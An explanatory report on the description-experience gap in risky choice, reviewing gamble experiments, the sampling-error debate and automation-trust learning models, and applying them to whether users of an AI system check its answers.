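# The description-experience gap and how people learn an AI system's reliability

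## What is the description-experience gap, and why might it matter for AI?

The description-experience gap is a systematic difference between the choices people make from stated probabilities and those they make from experienced outcomes. People tend to choose as if a rare outcome were more likely than it is when they read its probability, and less likely than it is when they learn about it by trying the options many times. Psychologists established this pattern in the early 2000s with small monetary gambles. The gap may also matter for AI, because errors by a usually reliable system are rare bad outcomes, and users learn about them both from what they are told and from their own use.

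*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) introduced the idea with a disagreement between parents and doctors. A parent who looks up the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis reads that up to 1 child in 1,000 develops a high fever and about 1 in 14,000 has a seizure. The doctor can read the same figures but also remembers many vaccinations after which nothing happened. The two may disagree about whether to vaccinate even if both have the numbers right.

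The parent learns from description, a summary in words, numbers or pictures that someone else has prepared. The doctor also learns from experience, by seeing outcomes one at a time. Giving a rare outcome too much or too little "weight" refers to the choices a person makes. The term comes from prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. In that theory, a person multiplies the value of each outcome by a decision weight, which researchers infer from the person's choices. This weight may differ from the probability the person would state if asked. Hertwig and colleagues counted an outcome as rare if its probability was 20% or less, a cutoff that they called somewhat arbitrary and that later researchers have mostly kept.

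### The original experiments

Barron and Erev (2003) had participants choose between two unmarked buttons a few hundred times, in experiments they describe in *Small feedback-based decisions and their limited correspondence to description-based decisions*. Nobody described the payoff distributions, so participants could learn about them only from the outcomes of their earlier clicks. In one problem, the first button always paid 3, while the second paid 4 with a probability of 80% and otherwise nothing. Participants chose the second button 63% of the time. When Kahneman and Tversky had put the same choice to people in writing, once and without feedback, only 20% took the gamble. The rare outcome, getting nothing, seems to have deterred people far more when they read its probability than when they learned about it by clicking.

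In the problem closest to the subject of this report, participants chose between two buttons over 400 clicks. One button always lost them 3 points. The other was a gamble with a 90% chance of losing nothing and a 10% chance of losing 32 points, which made it slightly worse on average (a loss of 3.2 points a click). *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events* (Barron and Yechiam, 2009) reprints the results, in which the gamble received 60% of all clicks, though this does not mean that 60% of participants preferred it. When the points were gains instead of losses, so that participants chose between a 10% chance of winning 32 points and a sure 3, the gamble received only 28% of clicks, even though it was now better on average. *Note on "Small Feedback-based Decisions and Their Limited Correspondence to Description-based Decisions"* (Blavatskyy, 2003) points out that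 in both cases the more popular button was the one that gave the better result nine times in ten.

Unlike Kahneman and Tversky's participants, those participants both learned from experience and chose repeatedly. To separate these two differences, Hertwig and colleagues gave six problems to 100 students at the Technion. Half read descriptions of the options. The other half saw two buttons and could click on them as often as they liked, with nothing at stake, until they felt ready to pick one for a single draw that counted. Each student worked on three of the problems, so each percentage below is based on 25 people.

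| First option, against second option | Rare outcome | Chose the first option after reading | Chose the first option after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of 4, against a sure 3 | getting nothing | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of 4, against a 25% chance of 3 | winning 4 | 64% | 44% |
| 10% chance of losing 32, against a sure loss of 3 | losing 32 | 36% | 72% |
| 80% chance of losing 4, against a sure loss of 3 | losing nothing | 72% | 44% |
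| 10% chance of 32, against a sure 3 | winning 32 | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of 32, against a 25% chance of 3 | winning 32 | 64% | 12% |

The groups differed by 36 percentage points on average, and only the difference in the second problem could plausibly be due to chance. Experience made people bolder when the rare outcome was bad (the first and third rows) and more cautious when it was good. An AI system that seldom fails is like the problems in the first and third rows, because its rare outcome is bad.

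Later work has confirmed the direction of the effect but found it smaller. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) pooled experiments like the 2004 one and found an average gap of 9.7 percentage points. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021) reports a gap of 18.7 points when one option is a gamble and the other a certainty, and 7 points when both are gambles. The choice between relying on an AI system and doing the work some safer way will often be between a gamble and a certainty. In such choices, the gap also grows as the outcome gets rarer.

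### Three ways to give people experience

*The description–experience gap in risky choice* (Hertwig and Erev, 2009) compares three versions of the button task that laboratories have used. The versions differ in what a person risks while learning and in what the person sees.

- In the sampling set-up, people click freely without gaining or losing anything, stop when they like, and then make one choice that counts. The 2004 experiment worked this way.
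- With partial feedback, every click counts from the start, and people see only the payoff of the button they pressed. They have to trade off learning more about the other button against using the one that has done well so far. Barron and Erev's gambles worked this way.
- With full feedback, every click again counts, but people also see what the other button would have paid. Nobody needs to give up a payoff in order to learn.

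Hertwig and Erev found the gap in all three. The 2004 results also had a correlation of .93 with Barron and Erev's across the six problems, and Hertwig and colleagues concluded that the gap depended on direct experience of outcomes rather than on repeated choice.

Camilleri and Newell (2011), in *Description- versus experience-based choice*, cast some doubt on that conclusion. They gave 120 students in Australia either written descriptions or one of the three set-ups. Everyone in the experience groups had exactly 100 clicks per problem, enough for the rare outcome to appear at about its true rate. They then measured how often people chose the option that looks better if one underweights the rare outcome. People chose it 37.5% of the time after descriptions, 51.9% after sampling without stakes (close to indifference), 76.3% with partial feedback and 75% with full feedback. So when people had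 seen plenty of outcomes, clear underweighting appeared only among those who had been making choices with consequences all along. This is one experiment with four problems, but it matters here because people who use an AI system for their work mostly make such choices from the start, and few try out a hundred answers without stakes before making a single decision.

Erev writes in *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems* that feedback leads most people to behave as if they believed that "it won't happen to me."

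### What counts as description and experience with an AI system

For an AI system, description is anything users are told about its reliability. The simplest example is an accuracy figure. In the experiment reported in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were told that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. A standing disclaimer that the system can make mistakes is also description, though it gives no probability, and so is a list of the tasks at which the system is weak. Confidence scores are more specific because the system attaches one to each suggestion. *Learning to Trust* (2026) treats them as signals whose meaning users have to work out, because a system can be overconfident or underconfident.

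Such statements can change what people do. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024) describes a lie-detection task in which participants could switch to an AI's guess. They relied on the AI less when they learned that it was less accurate than they had expected, but their reliance stayed about the same when the disclosed accuracy matched their expectations. The effect of an accuracy figure therefore depends on what people already expected.

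An AI user's experience is the series of outputs they have seen turn out right or wrong. In button experiments, each click shows its payoff immediately as a number, whereas an error in an AI-written summary may surface weeks later, or never. In *The Future of Decisions From Experience*, Olschewski, Luckman and colleagues (2023) list features of real decisions that the standard experiments leave out, including delayed feedback, prior knowledge and other people's experiences. They also give an example of a laboratory pattern that doesn't carry over. People in the button experiments avoid options with a small chance of a very high return, but investors seem to like shares that offer one. Findings about gambles therefore suggest hypotheses about AI users, which need testing with AI systems or at least with automated aids.

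Such hypotheses can be organised with Hertwig and Wulff's framework, which distinguishes whether a person facing a risk has description only, experience only, both or neither. They use the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella as an example. A first-time parent has only description and may give too much weight to rare side effects. A doctor who relies only on memory is likely to give them too little weight. If 2 children in 10,000 have a seizure after the vaccine, a doctor would have to give 3,466 doses to have an even chance of seeing one. When someone has both description and experience, the two can conflict. Hertwig and Wulff's examples include workers who have read a warning about hazardous noise and then worked many shifts with no apparent harm. Research on the gap cannot help when people have neither, as in the first days of a new disease.

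The same division applies to AI users. Someone who has read about a system's error rate but never used it has only description, while someone who has used it daily for a year without reading the documentation has only experience. Most regular users have some of both, since disclaimers tend to appear on the same screen as the answers. AI errors are usually far more common than seizures after vaccination, so a regular user will encounter some fairly soon, but may not recognise them.

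### Trust, reliance and the two ways to get it wrong

The description-experience gap concerns what people do, and with AI systems that is reliance, which means acting on an output. Trust is an attitude, and people may not rely most on the source they trust most. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) reports on students who could get help from AI or from teaching staff. In interviews and think-aloud sessions, the students considered the staff more expert and reliable, but were reluctant to ask them because the AI was always available and asking it carried no risk of embarrassment. A questionnaire about trust would have poorly predicted where these students went for answers. For the same reason, a survey in which users say they know AI makes mistakes does not show that they check its work.

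Over-reliance means acting on an AI output that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting one that is right. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports an experiment that measured both. Participants chose an answer, saw the AI's suggestion, and could then switch. When the AI was wrong, participants who had used AI before switched to its answer 32.3% of the time, compared with 40.2% for those who had not. When the participants were wrong and the AI was right, those with experience also switched slightly less often, 47.1% compared with 51.0%. Participants had this experience before the study began, so the figures do not measure what anyone learned from this particular system. They do illustrate a general difficulty, that a more sceptical user avoids some errors but commits others. The goal is calibration, a match between how much people rely on the system and how reliable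 it actually is on the task at hand.

### A running example

Suppose that an AI system answers a stream of similar questions and is right 95% of the time, and that a user can't tell from an answer itself whether it is wrong. Checking an answer always takes 1 minute and catches any error. If the user accepts a wrong answer without checking it, the repair work takes 30 minutes.

| | Answer is right (95%) | Answer is wrong (5%) | Average cost |
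|---|---|---|---|
| Check | 1 minute | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Accept unchecked | 0 minutes | 30 minutes | 1.5 minutes |

Checking is the better policy. Over 100 answers it takes 100 minutes, while accepting everything loses an expected 150. Yet on any single answer, accepting turns out better 19 times in 20. Barron and Erev's gamble on losing 32 points involved a similar choice between a small sure loss and a rare large one. Barron and Yechiam used a similar pair, a sure loss of 3 against a 15% chance of losing 20, and their participants took the gamble in 74% of rounds. In both studies, the gamble had about the same expected loss as the sure option, whereas accepting answers unchecked takes 50% more time on average than checking them. That larger difference might be easier to notice.

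If the pattern from gambling carries over, a user who has only read "wrong 5% of the time, and each error takes half an hour to repair" will tend to check answers, and a user who has accepted a few dozen answers will tend to stop checking. The first user does better in this example, but only because errors take so long to repair. If a repair took 10 minutes instead of 30, accepting an answer unchecked would lose the user half a minute on average, and a user who gave errors too much weight would waste time on checks.

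The example also assumes that users discover errors. A user who checks an answer learns whether it was right, and so how much repair work accepting it would have caused. A user who accepts a wrong answer finds out when they have to repair the damage, and already knows how much work checking takes. Either way, the user has full feedback, because they learn the outcomes of both options. Users don't get full feedback if they accept wrong answers and never find out, or if they abandon the system after a bad error and see no more of its answers.

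Two questions therefore need evidence from people who use AI systems or other automated aids. Does experience affect their behaviour more than statements about reliability do? And does experience mislead them into accepting too much of the output, as the gambles suggest, or too little, after they have seen an error for themselves?

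## Why do rare outcomes lose weight when people learn from experience?

Psychologists have a standard formula for the extra weight people give to rare outcomes when they read the probabilities. They have several explanations for why experience has the opposite effect, and they disagree about how much each contributes. People may try the options too few times to see the rare outcome, or they may see it but think of only a handful of past outcomes when they choose. If the first explanation is right, people who use an AI system for long enough should come to give its rare errors the right weight, but if the second is right, they may never do so.

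### How a stated probability gains weight

In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman published a revised version of prospect theory, called cumulative prospect theory. For a gamble with a single possible loss of probability $p$, the decision weight is

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\delta}}{\left(p^{\delta} + (1-p)^{\delta}\right)^{1/\delta}}$$

If $\delta$ is 1, the weight equals the probability. If it is somewhat lower, small probabilities get too much weight and large ones too little. Tversky and Kahneman estimated $\delta$ at 0.69 for losses, which gives a stated probability of 1% a weight of about 4%, 5% a weight of about 11%, and 90% a weight of about 77%.

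In the running example, a user who accepts an answer unchecked has a 5% chance of losing 30 minutes, and checking it takes 1 minute. A user who has read these figures and gives the error a weight of 11% will treat accepting as an average loss of 3.3 minutes, and so will check.

The theory also assumes that a loss of 30 minutes feels less than 30 times as bad as a loss of 1 minute. Tversky and Kahneman modeled this by raising losses to the power 0.88, so that 30 minutes count as about 20. If the user gave the error its true weight of 5%, accepting and checking would be almost equal. With a weight of 11%, accepting counts as a loss of 2.2 and checking as a loss of 1. So in this example the theory predicts checking only because it gives the rare error extra weight. Tversky and Kahneman estimated both the power and the weighting from choices about money, and people may treat lost time differently.

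### Small samples often contain no errors

Now suppose a user has read nothing about the system and accepts its answers without checking them. The chance that the first five are all correct is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. If they are, accepting them has done the user no harm, and checking them would have taken 5 minutes. After 20 answers, the chance of having seen no error is still 36%.

The table below shows how often a user's own record would favour accepting, if the user discovers every error.

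| Answers accepted | Chance of no errors so far | Chance that accepting has cost less than checking would have |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 77% |
| 20 | 36% | 36% |
| 40 | 13% | 40% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 26% |

The last column doesn't fall steadily because one error in 20 answers makes accepting look worse than checking, but one error in 40 makes it look better. Even after 100 answers, about a quarter of users would have a record that favours the worse policy.

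A small sample is also more likely to contain too few rare outcomes than too many. Hertwig and colleagues illustrate this with 1,000 people who each draw 20 times from a gamble in which the rare outcome has a probability of 10%. About 285 will see it twice, the expected number, while 392 will see it less often and 323 more often. The average is still two because some people see the outcome far more often than that.

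In their experiment, people clicked a median of 15 times per problem, about seven times on each button. 78% saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. People's choices depended on what they had seen. In the problem with a 10% chance of losing 32 points, all 12 people who had seen the loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with 6 of the 13 who had seen it at least as often as expected.

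Wulff and colleagues found the same thing on a much larger scale, in 45,239 decisions from experience made by 4,400 people. People who could decide when to stop clicked a median of 20 times, or 14 when one of the options was safe. In 36% of these cases, at least one possible outcome never appeared. The frequencies people saw matched the true probabilities in only 1% of cases. Wulff and colleagues concluded that this mismatch, called sampling error, was the largest cause of the gap.

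The gap averaged 9.7 percentage points when measured by choices of the option that looks better to someone who underweights the rarest outcome, and 13.4 points when measured by choices that fit cumulative prospect theory. The kind of choice affected the gap more than the measure did. The gap was much smaller when people chose between two gambles than when they chose between a gamble and a safe option, perhaps because both gambles can have a rare outcome and the effects then cancel. It shrank somewhat as people worked through more problems, but paying them according to their choices made no detectable difference.

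One suggestion is that people stop sampling so early because small samples make choices look easy. In these experiments, the average payoffs that people had seen from the two options typically differed by about 40%, whereas the true averages in the described problems differed by 19%. The choice between accepting and checking an AI's answer would also look easy to a user who has accepted five correct answers. Accepting seems to have no downside and checking takes a minute each time, so the user has little reason to investigate further.

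### Relying on a few remembered outcomes

In the experiments where choices had consequences from the first click, people kept favouring the gamble with the rare loss over hundreds of rounds, long after they had seen that loss many times. Sampling error alone can't explain this, because its effect would gradually disappear as people saw more outcomes. Erev explains it by assuming that people base their choices on a small sample of their past experiences, even when they have had many.

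The same arithmetic applies when a user relies on a small sample of remembered uses. If each use has a 5% chance of an error, most samples of up to 13 past uses will contain none, because 0.95¹³ is just above one half. Someone who thinks back to three randomly chosen uses will recall no error 86% of the time. This is as true after 1,000 uses as after 50, so more experience would not make such a user check more often.

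Erev also reports an experiment very similar to the running example. People repeatedly chose between a sure loss of 1 and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20. They had read these odds. In the first five rounds, without feedback, they took the gamble 49% of the time. Once they saw the results of both options after each round, they took it 65% of the time. They had read that the loss of 20 was possible, so ignorance of it can't explain the change. However, the two options were equally good on average, while in the running example accepting is clearly worse.

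Models that assume people rely on a small sample of remembered outcomes have done well in competitions to predict people's choices in new problems. Other processes could produce the same choices, though, so this success doesn't prove that people actually recall a few cases. Psychologists have also fitted learning models to people's judgements of automated systems.

### Recency

People may rely most on the latest few outcomes, which would usually give a rare outcome little influence because it's unlikely to be among them. Hertwig and colleagues tested whether people do this by splitting each person's clicks into an earlier and a later half. The average payoffs in the later half correctly predicted 75% of final choices, compared with 59% for the earlier half.

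Later results were mixed. Of 21 analyses that Wulff and colleagues reviewed, 10 found that recent outcomes had more influence, nine found no difference, and two found that early outcomes had more. When they pooled the raw data, they found a recency effect only where people could decide when to stop sampling. There was none when the experimenter fixed the number of clicks, even though those samples were often longer and people had more to forget. Fading memory is therefore an unlikely explanation. People may instead stop sampling when the latest outcomes make one option look good, which would make those outcomes agree with the choice that follows. Someone trying out an AI system might likewise stop testing and adopt it after a run of good answers.

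People also give more weight to recent outcomes when every choice counts. In an experiment by Barron and Yechiam, participants could take a gamble with a 15% chance of a loss. They took it in 77% of rounds that followed a good outcome, but in only 56% of rounds that came straight after the loss. This caution may not last long. Erev describes a "wavy" pattern that he found with Plonsky and Teodorescu, in which people's response to a rare extreme outcome is weakest three rounds after it occurs and strongest 11 to 16 rounds after it.

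One suggested explanation is that people look for patterns. When they face a choice, they think of past occasions that followed a similar run of outcomes. In a gamble with a 10% chance of a loss, someone at round 64 who has seen no loss in the last three rounds has about 44 similar occasions to draw on, while someone who has just seen one has about five. There is a 59% chance that none of those five occasions brought a loss, so the person may well take the gamble again. If AI users behave this way, their caution after an error would fade within a few uses and then partly return.

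### Memory for extreme outcomes

The mechanisms described so far would all make users too relaxed about errors. Memory can also have the opposite effect, because people remember the best and worst outcomes especially well. Madan, Ludvig and Spetch (2013), in *Remembering the best and worst of times*, proposed an "extreme-outcome rule", in which this memory bias leads people to overweight the largest gains and losses.

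The extreme-outcome rule helps to explain differences between description and experience that have nothing to do with rarity. In the first experiment in *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins* (Ludvig and Spetch, 2011), 56 students chose between a sure gain of 20 points and an even chance of gaining 0 or 40, and between a sure loss of 20 and an even chance of losing 0 or 40. When they read the odds, they gambled more with losses than with gains. When they learned the odds by opening doors on a screen, they gambled more with gains. Both results of each gamble were common, so underweighting rare outcomes cannot explain the difference. The choices made from experience fit the extreme-outcome rule, because winning 40 and losing 40 were the best and worst possible outcomes in the session.

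In the running example, the half-hour repair is both rare and the worst outcome. Its rarity should make users neglect it, but its severity should make them remember it. *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* (Mason, Ludvig and colleagues, 2023) tested this combination with 250 students, who made several hundred choices and saw the results of both options each time. One group chose between a sure loss of 4 points and a 10% chance of losing 40, the largest loss in the session. They took the gamble 79% of the time in the second half of the experiment. The other group chose between a sure gain of 36 and a gamble that usually paid 40 but had a 10% chance of paying nothing. This rare outcome was bad but not extreme, and people took the gamble 91% of the time.

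So the extreme loss seems to have made people somewhat more careful, but most still chose as if they were ignoring it. The comparison is imperfect because the extreme outcome was a loss and the other was a missed gain, which people may treat differently. Mason and colleagues reproduced the general pattern by simulating a person who recalls three past outcomes and is slightly more likely to recall extreme ones.

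The extra weight on extreme outcomes also seems to last. *People Consistently Overweight Extreme Outcomes in Risky Choices, Even after Long Delays* reports a preregistered experiment in which 277 people learned about a set of gambles and chose between them up to seven days later. It is less clear which outcomes count as extreme. Perhaps only the very best and worst get extra weight, or perhaps an outcome's weight grows with its distance from the middle of the range. The experiments in *What is an extreme outcome in risky choice?* compared these two accounts, and neither fully explained people's choices. This makes it hard to predict whether a user who once lost 30 minutes to an error would also give extra weight to errors that lost them 10 minutes.

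First impressions might matter too. *Effects of Initial Experiences on Risky Choice* (Ludvig, McMillan and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 382 students in which the odds of winning gambles changed during the session. Some participants had favourable odds first and unfavourable odds later, and others had the reverse. Once the odds were the same for everyone, the early experience made no difference. In a third experiment, with 390 students, the researchers added an option with unusually high and low payoffs. It affected people's choices between the other options if it was there from the start, but not if it was added later.

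A run of errors in the first week need not permanently distort a user's view of how often an AI system fails, although the worst early error might affect how bad later ones seem. However, Ludvig and colleagues made participants open every door from time to time. An AI user who has a bad start can stop using the system, and then has no later successes to correct the impression (the hot stove effect).

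### Is the gap only sampling error?

Some psychologists doubt that experience changes how people weigh rare outcomes. Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, pointed out that people can't underweight an outcome they have never seen. If 100 people each draw eight times from a gamble with a 2.5% chance of winning 32 points, about 82 of them will see only zeros. Preferring another option is then sensible given what they know.

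Fox and Hadar reanalyzed the data from the 2004 experiment. When they applied prospect theory to the true probabilities, it correctly predicted only 27% of the choices people had made from experience. When they used the frequencies each person had actually seen, it predicted 69%, slightly more than the 63% it predicted for people who had read the odds. They also ran a similar experiment with 46 students, whose estimates of the probabilities were close to the frequencies they had seen. Fox and Hadar concluded that the apparent underweighting was almost entirely statistical and needed no new psychological theory.

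In *Information asymmetry in decision from description versus decision from experience*, Hadar and Fox (2009) added that descriptions also show people which outcomes are possible and which are certain. Someone who has clicked a button seven times and received 3 points each time doesn't know that it always gives 3. Similarly, AI users can learn from a warning that a particular kind of error exists, which they couldn't learn from a run of correct answers.

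The first of two main replies draws on people who did see representative samples. Wulff and colleagues selected cases where the frequencies people saw were within 10% of the true probabilities. In five of the six problems with enough such cases, a gap in the usual direction remained. They also reviewed experiments designed to reduce or remove sampling error, for example by making people draw 100 times. The average gap in these was 14.8 points, but individual results ranged from 3.5 to 26.1, and some of the methods created new problems. For example, if someone who sampled only zeros is matched with someone who reads a description of those same zeros, both face a trivial choice and will agree regardless of how people treat rare outcomes.

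The second reply comes from experiments in which every choice counts. In these, as in Camilleri and Newell's experiment, people clearly underweight rare outcomes even when they have seen them at about their true rate. Fox and Hadar aimed their criticism at free sampling, and it is much weaker here.

*The reversed description-experience gap* (Glöckner, Hilbig and colleagues, 2016) reports a gap in the opposite direction. It uses two older data sets and three new experiments, and takes account of the outcomes people actually sampled. In these data, people gave small probabilities too much weight after both reading and sampling, and more so after sampling. The paper attributes this largely to regression to the mean. People's estimates of what they have seen are imprecise, and an estimate of an outcome seen 5% of the time has far more room to be too high than too low.

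Experience can seem to give rare outcomes both too little weight and too much because the two findings rest on different comparisons, as Tiede, Gaissmaier and Pachur (2025) point out in *Is There a Description–Experience Gap*. The original finding comes from comparing people's choices with the true probabilities, and the reversed one from comparing them with the frequencies people saw. Suppose that the true error rate is 5%, but a user has seen one error in 50 answers, a rate of 2%, and behaves as if the rate were 3%. This user overweights errors relative to their own experience but underweights them relative to the true rate. At 3%, accepting an answer would seem to lose the user 0.9 minutes on average, so they would still accept it.

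We may not need to assume that people weigh probabilities when they learn from experience, because they could simply choose whatever has worked better on average. Wulff and colleagues found that people did so 89% of the time when their sample lacked one of the possible outcomes, and 66% of the time when it was complete. People who had read the odds chose the option with the better average only 55% of the time. Direct estimates of the weighting are also inconclusive. Of the published analyses that Wulff and colleagues reviewed, 12 found underweighting after experience and 14 found overweighting.

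This dispute matters little for new users of an AI system, who are likely to accept too much of its output if they have seen no errors, whatever the psychological explanation. It matters more for people who have used a system hundreds of times and have seen it fail at its true rate. Experiments with free sampling leave it unclear how these people would behave, but experiments with repeated real choices suggest they would still give errors too little weight.

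Tiede and colleagues also studied choices between an option people had read about and one they had sampled. An AI user faces such a choice when comparing a familiar system with a new one that has a published accuracy figure. In these mixed choices, people weighed both options in the same way and showed no general preference for either, which suggests that differences in weighting depend on the whole set of options. Sampling error could still lead a user to prefer a familiar system if they happen to have seen few of its errors.

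### What people believe and what they do

Users who underweight errors may still overestimate how often errors occur. Barron and Yechiam found this pattern in an experiment where 24 students chose repeatedly between a sure loss of 3 points and a gamble with a 15% chance of losing 20. During the last 50 of 100 rounds, the students also estimated how likely the large loss was to come next. Their average estimate was 27%, although the loss had occurred in about 16% of rounds. At 27%, the gamble would have lost an average of 5.4 points a round, nearly twice the sure loss, yet the students took it in 80% of those 50 rounds.

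Estimates and choices conflicted for 15 of the 24 students, and all 15 overestimated the chance of a loss while choosing as if it were unlikely. The result therefore wasn't caused by cautious people giving high estimates while others took the risks. A taste for risk doesn't explain it either. In a later experiment, 20 students could take a sure 2.7 points or a 15% chance of winning 18. They estimated the chance of winning at 21% but still chose the sure points 77% of the time.

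Barron and Yechiam think that people draw on memory differently when they judge how common an event is and when they make a choice. A rare event stands out, so it comes to mind easily when someone asks how common it is. But people base a choice on a few past outcomes, which usually don't include the rare event. Recent outcomes also affected choices and estimates in opposite ways. Right after a large loss, the students became more careful, but they put the chance of another loss at 18%, compared with 28% after a good outcome.

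A survey of 85 Israeli students about suicide bombings during the second intifada found a similar split. Students asked about their behaviour said they were more cautious on the day after a fatal attack than after a day without one, but those asked about the risk said another attack was less likely on the day after an attack. An AI user who has just found an error might likewise check the next answer while believing it's probably fine.

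People's estimates also depend on how the question is asked. In the first experiment of *Probabilistic Representation Differences between Decisions from Description and Decisions from Experience* (Nie, Hu and colleagues, 2024), 60 students either read about gambles or sampled them, then estimated how likely the gamble was to pay. Those who had sampled were more accurate when they gave a frequency than when they gave a percentage. Asking users how many of a system's last 20 answers were wrong may therefore be a better way to find out what they have learned about its errors than asking for an error rate. However, a more accurate estimate still wouldn't show whether the user checks the system's answers.

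People's stated beliefs partly predict their choices. Among the 40 students in Barron and Yechiam's second experiment, those who gave the bad outcome a higher probability took the gamble less often, with a correlation of −0.48. But as a group, they overestimated how likely the bad outcome was and still took the gamble 81% of the time. A survey of AI users might therefore identify the more careful ones but give a poor idea of how often they check the system's answers.

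## How do people estimate a system's reliability from watching it work?

When people see whether each of a system's answers was right, their estimates of its reliability move towards the true value but lag behind it and swing with the latest outcome. The clearest evidence comes from three experiments in which students classified ships using an automated aid. Unlike someone clicking unmarked buttons, the students had their own opinions about the right answer and could overrule the aid.

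### Watching an aid that changes

Jack Hutchinson and colleagues ran the experiments at the University of Western Australia. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues re-analysed them in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (2024) to work out how the students were learning. For each ship, students applied a set of rules to pick one of six types and said how confident they were. They then saw the aid's recommendation and accepted or rejected it. After learning the right answer, they used a slider to rate how likely the aid was to classify the next ship correctly. The analysis covers 240 students, leaving out 20 who did not seem to be taking the slider seriously.

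The aid's reliability changed in seven of the eight conditions, and nobody warned the students about the changes.

| Experiment | Condition | The aid's reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | 90% for 40 ships, then 75% for 80 |
| 1 | Low | 60% for 40 ships, then 75% for 80 |
| 2 | Start-high | 95%, 55%, 95%, 55%, for 40 ships each |
| 2 | Start-low | 55%, 95%, 55%, 95%, for 40 ships each |
| 2 | Constant | 75% for 160 ships |
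| 3 | Large, medium or small drop | 90% for 40 ships, then 30%, 50% or 70% for 40, then 90% for 80 |

On average, the students' estimates followed these changes but never fully caught up. *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability* (Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues, 2022), which covers the second and third experiments, reports that students who had seen the aid perform badly gave lower estimates later, when it was performing well.

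The latest outcome also had a large effect. Students thought the aid less likely to be right next time if it had just been wrong. Barron and Yechiam found the opposite with gambles, where people thought another large loss less likely just after suffering one. Perhaps people expect a gamble to even out, but take an aid's error as a sign that something has gone wrong with it. That suspicion would have been reasonable here, since the aid did get worse at some point in most of these conditions.

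### Three ways to update an estimate

Strickland and colleagues fitted several learning models to each student's estimates. The simplest Bayesian one assumes that the aid has a single fixed reliability. A person starts with a prior belief equivalent to having already seen $p$ correct answers and $q$ errors, and then adds the $C$ correct answers and $E$ errors they observe. Their estimate is

$$\frac{p + C}{p + q + C + E}$$

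This formula weights every past answer equally, so each new one changes the estimate less as the total grows. Someone who starts with $p = q = 1$ and sees 36 correct answers and four errors would estimate 88% reliability, and another error would lower that to 86%. After 360 correct answers and 40 errors, one more error would lower the estimate by only about a fifth of a percentage point. The formula is also slow to reflect changes in reliability. In the large-drop condition, someone who had seen 36 correct answers and four errors would still estimate 60% after 40 more ships at the aid's lower reliability of 30%.

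The delta rule instead moves the estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards the latest outcome:

$$r_t = r_{t-1} + \alpha\,(o_t - r_{t-1})$$

Here $r_t$ is the estimate after answer $t$, $o_t$ is 1 if that answer was correct and 0 if it was wrong, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The estimate is a weighted average of past outcomes, in which the latest has weight $\alpha$, the one before it $\alpha(1-\alpha)$, and so on. The last 23 answers carry about half the weight if $\alpha$ is 0.03, while the last two carry 58% if $\alpha$ is 0.35.

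Under the delta rule, errors also change the estimate more than successes do when a system is usually right. If a person estimates that a system is right 90% of the time, an error moves that estimate nine times as far as a correct answer does, because it is nine times as far from what the person expected. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) found that an automated system's failures change people's trust more than its successes do. For a reliable system, that difference alone does not show that people are oversensitive to failure.

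Automation researchers have long used equations like this. According to *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2023), Lee and Moray asked people running a simulated orange juice plant to rate their trust after each of 60 trials. They modelled each rating as a combination of the previous rating and the plant's recent performance and faults. Gao and Lee later proposed an equation for trust with essentially the same form as the delta rule, plus random noise. They used a matching equation for people's self-confidence, and treated the difference between trust and self-confidence as a person's preference for automation.

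A single delta rule fitted the ship data fairly well, but it could not match both the strong effect of the latest answer and the slow drift over dozens of ships. A learning rate high enough to match the effect of the latest answer makes the estimate change too quickly to match the slow drift. The model that fitted best overall runs a slow and a fast delta rule together from the same starting point. It assumes that people report the slow estimate unless the two differ by more than a threshold, when they report the fast one. A large difference suggests that the aid has recently changed, so older evidence is less useful.

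Strickland and colleagues compared the models with a score that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. The two-speed rule ranked first in seven of the eight conditions and second in the other. It would have ranked first there too without one student who answered unusually.

### One error and two errors

For students in the high condition of the first experiment, whose aid began at 90%, the fitted values averaged about 0.03 for the slow rate, 0.35 for the fast rate and 0.31 for the threshold. Suppose both estimates start at 90%, and the aid then makes two errors followed by a correct answer.

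| | Slow estimate | Fast estimate | Difference | Reported estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90% | 90% | 0 points | 90% |
| After one error | 87% | 59% | 29 points | 87% |
| After a second error | 85% | 38% | 47 points | 38% |
| After a correct answer | 85% | 60% | 25 points | 85% |

One error hardly changes confidence, a second one straight after it lowers confidence sharply, and a single correct answer restores nearly all of the loss. Real students' responses would have been less regular, because the values are group averages and the model adds random variation to each response. The difference after the first error is also only just below the threshold, so the confidence of someone with a threshold of 25 points would have dropped to 59% after one error.

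In the running example, where the system is right 95% of the time, about one user in five would see two errors in a row within the first 100 answers. But the slow estimate alone would change what a user does, if they acted on it. Accepting answers unchecked saves time only if errors are rarer than 1 in 30, which means a reliability above 96.7%. A user who starts with the correct estimate of 95% and updates it at the slow rate would pass 96.7% after 14 correct answers in a row, which happens about half the time. They would stop checking, start again after the next error, and then need 21 correct answers in a row before they stopped again. So even a user who starts with the right figure could often overestimate the system's reliability enough to stop checking, just because the slow estimate keeps moving.

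This extrapolates to rarer errors than the experiments mostly involved. The lowest error rate was 5%, in parts of the second experiment that each had two errors in 40 ships. People may also fail to act on their estimates, as Barron and Yechiam's students did.

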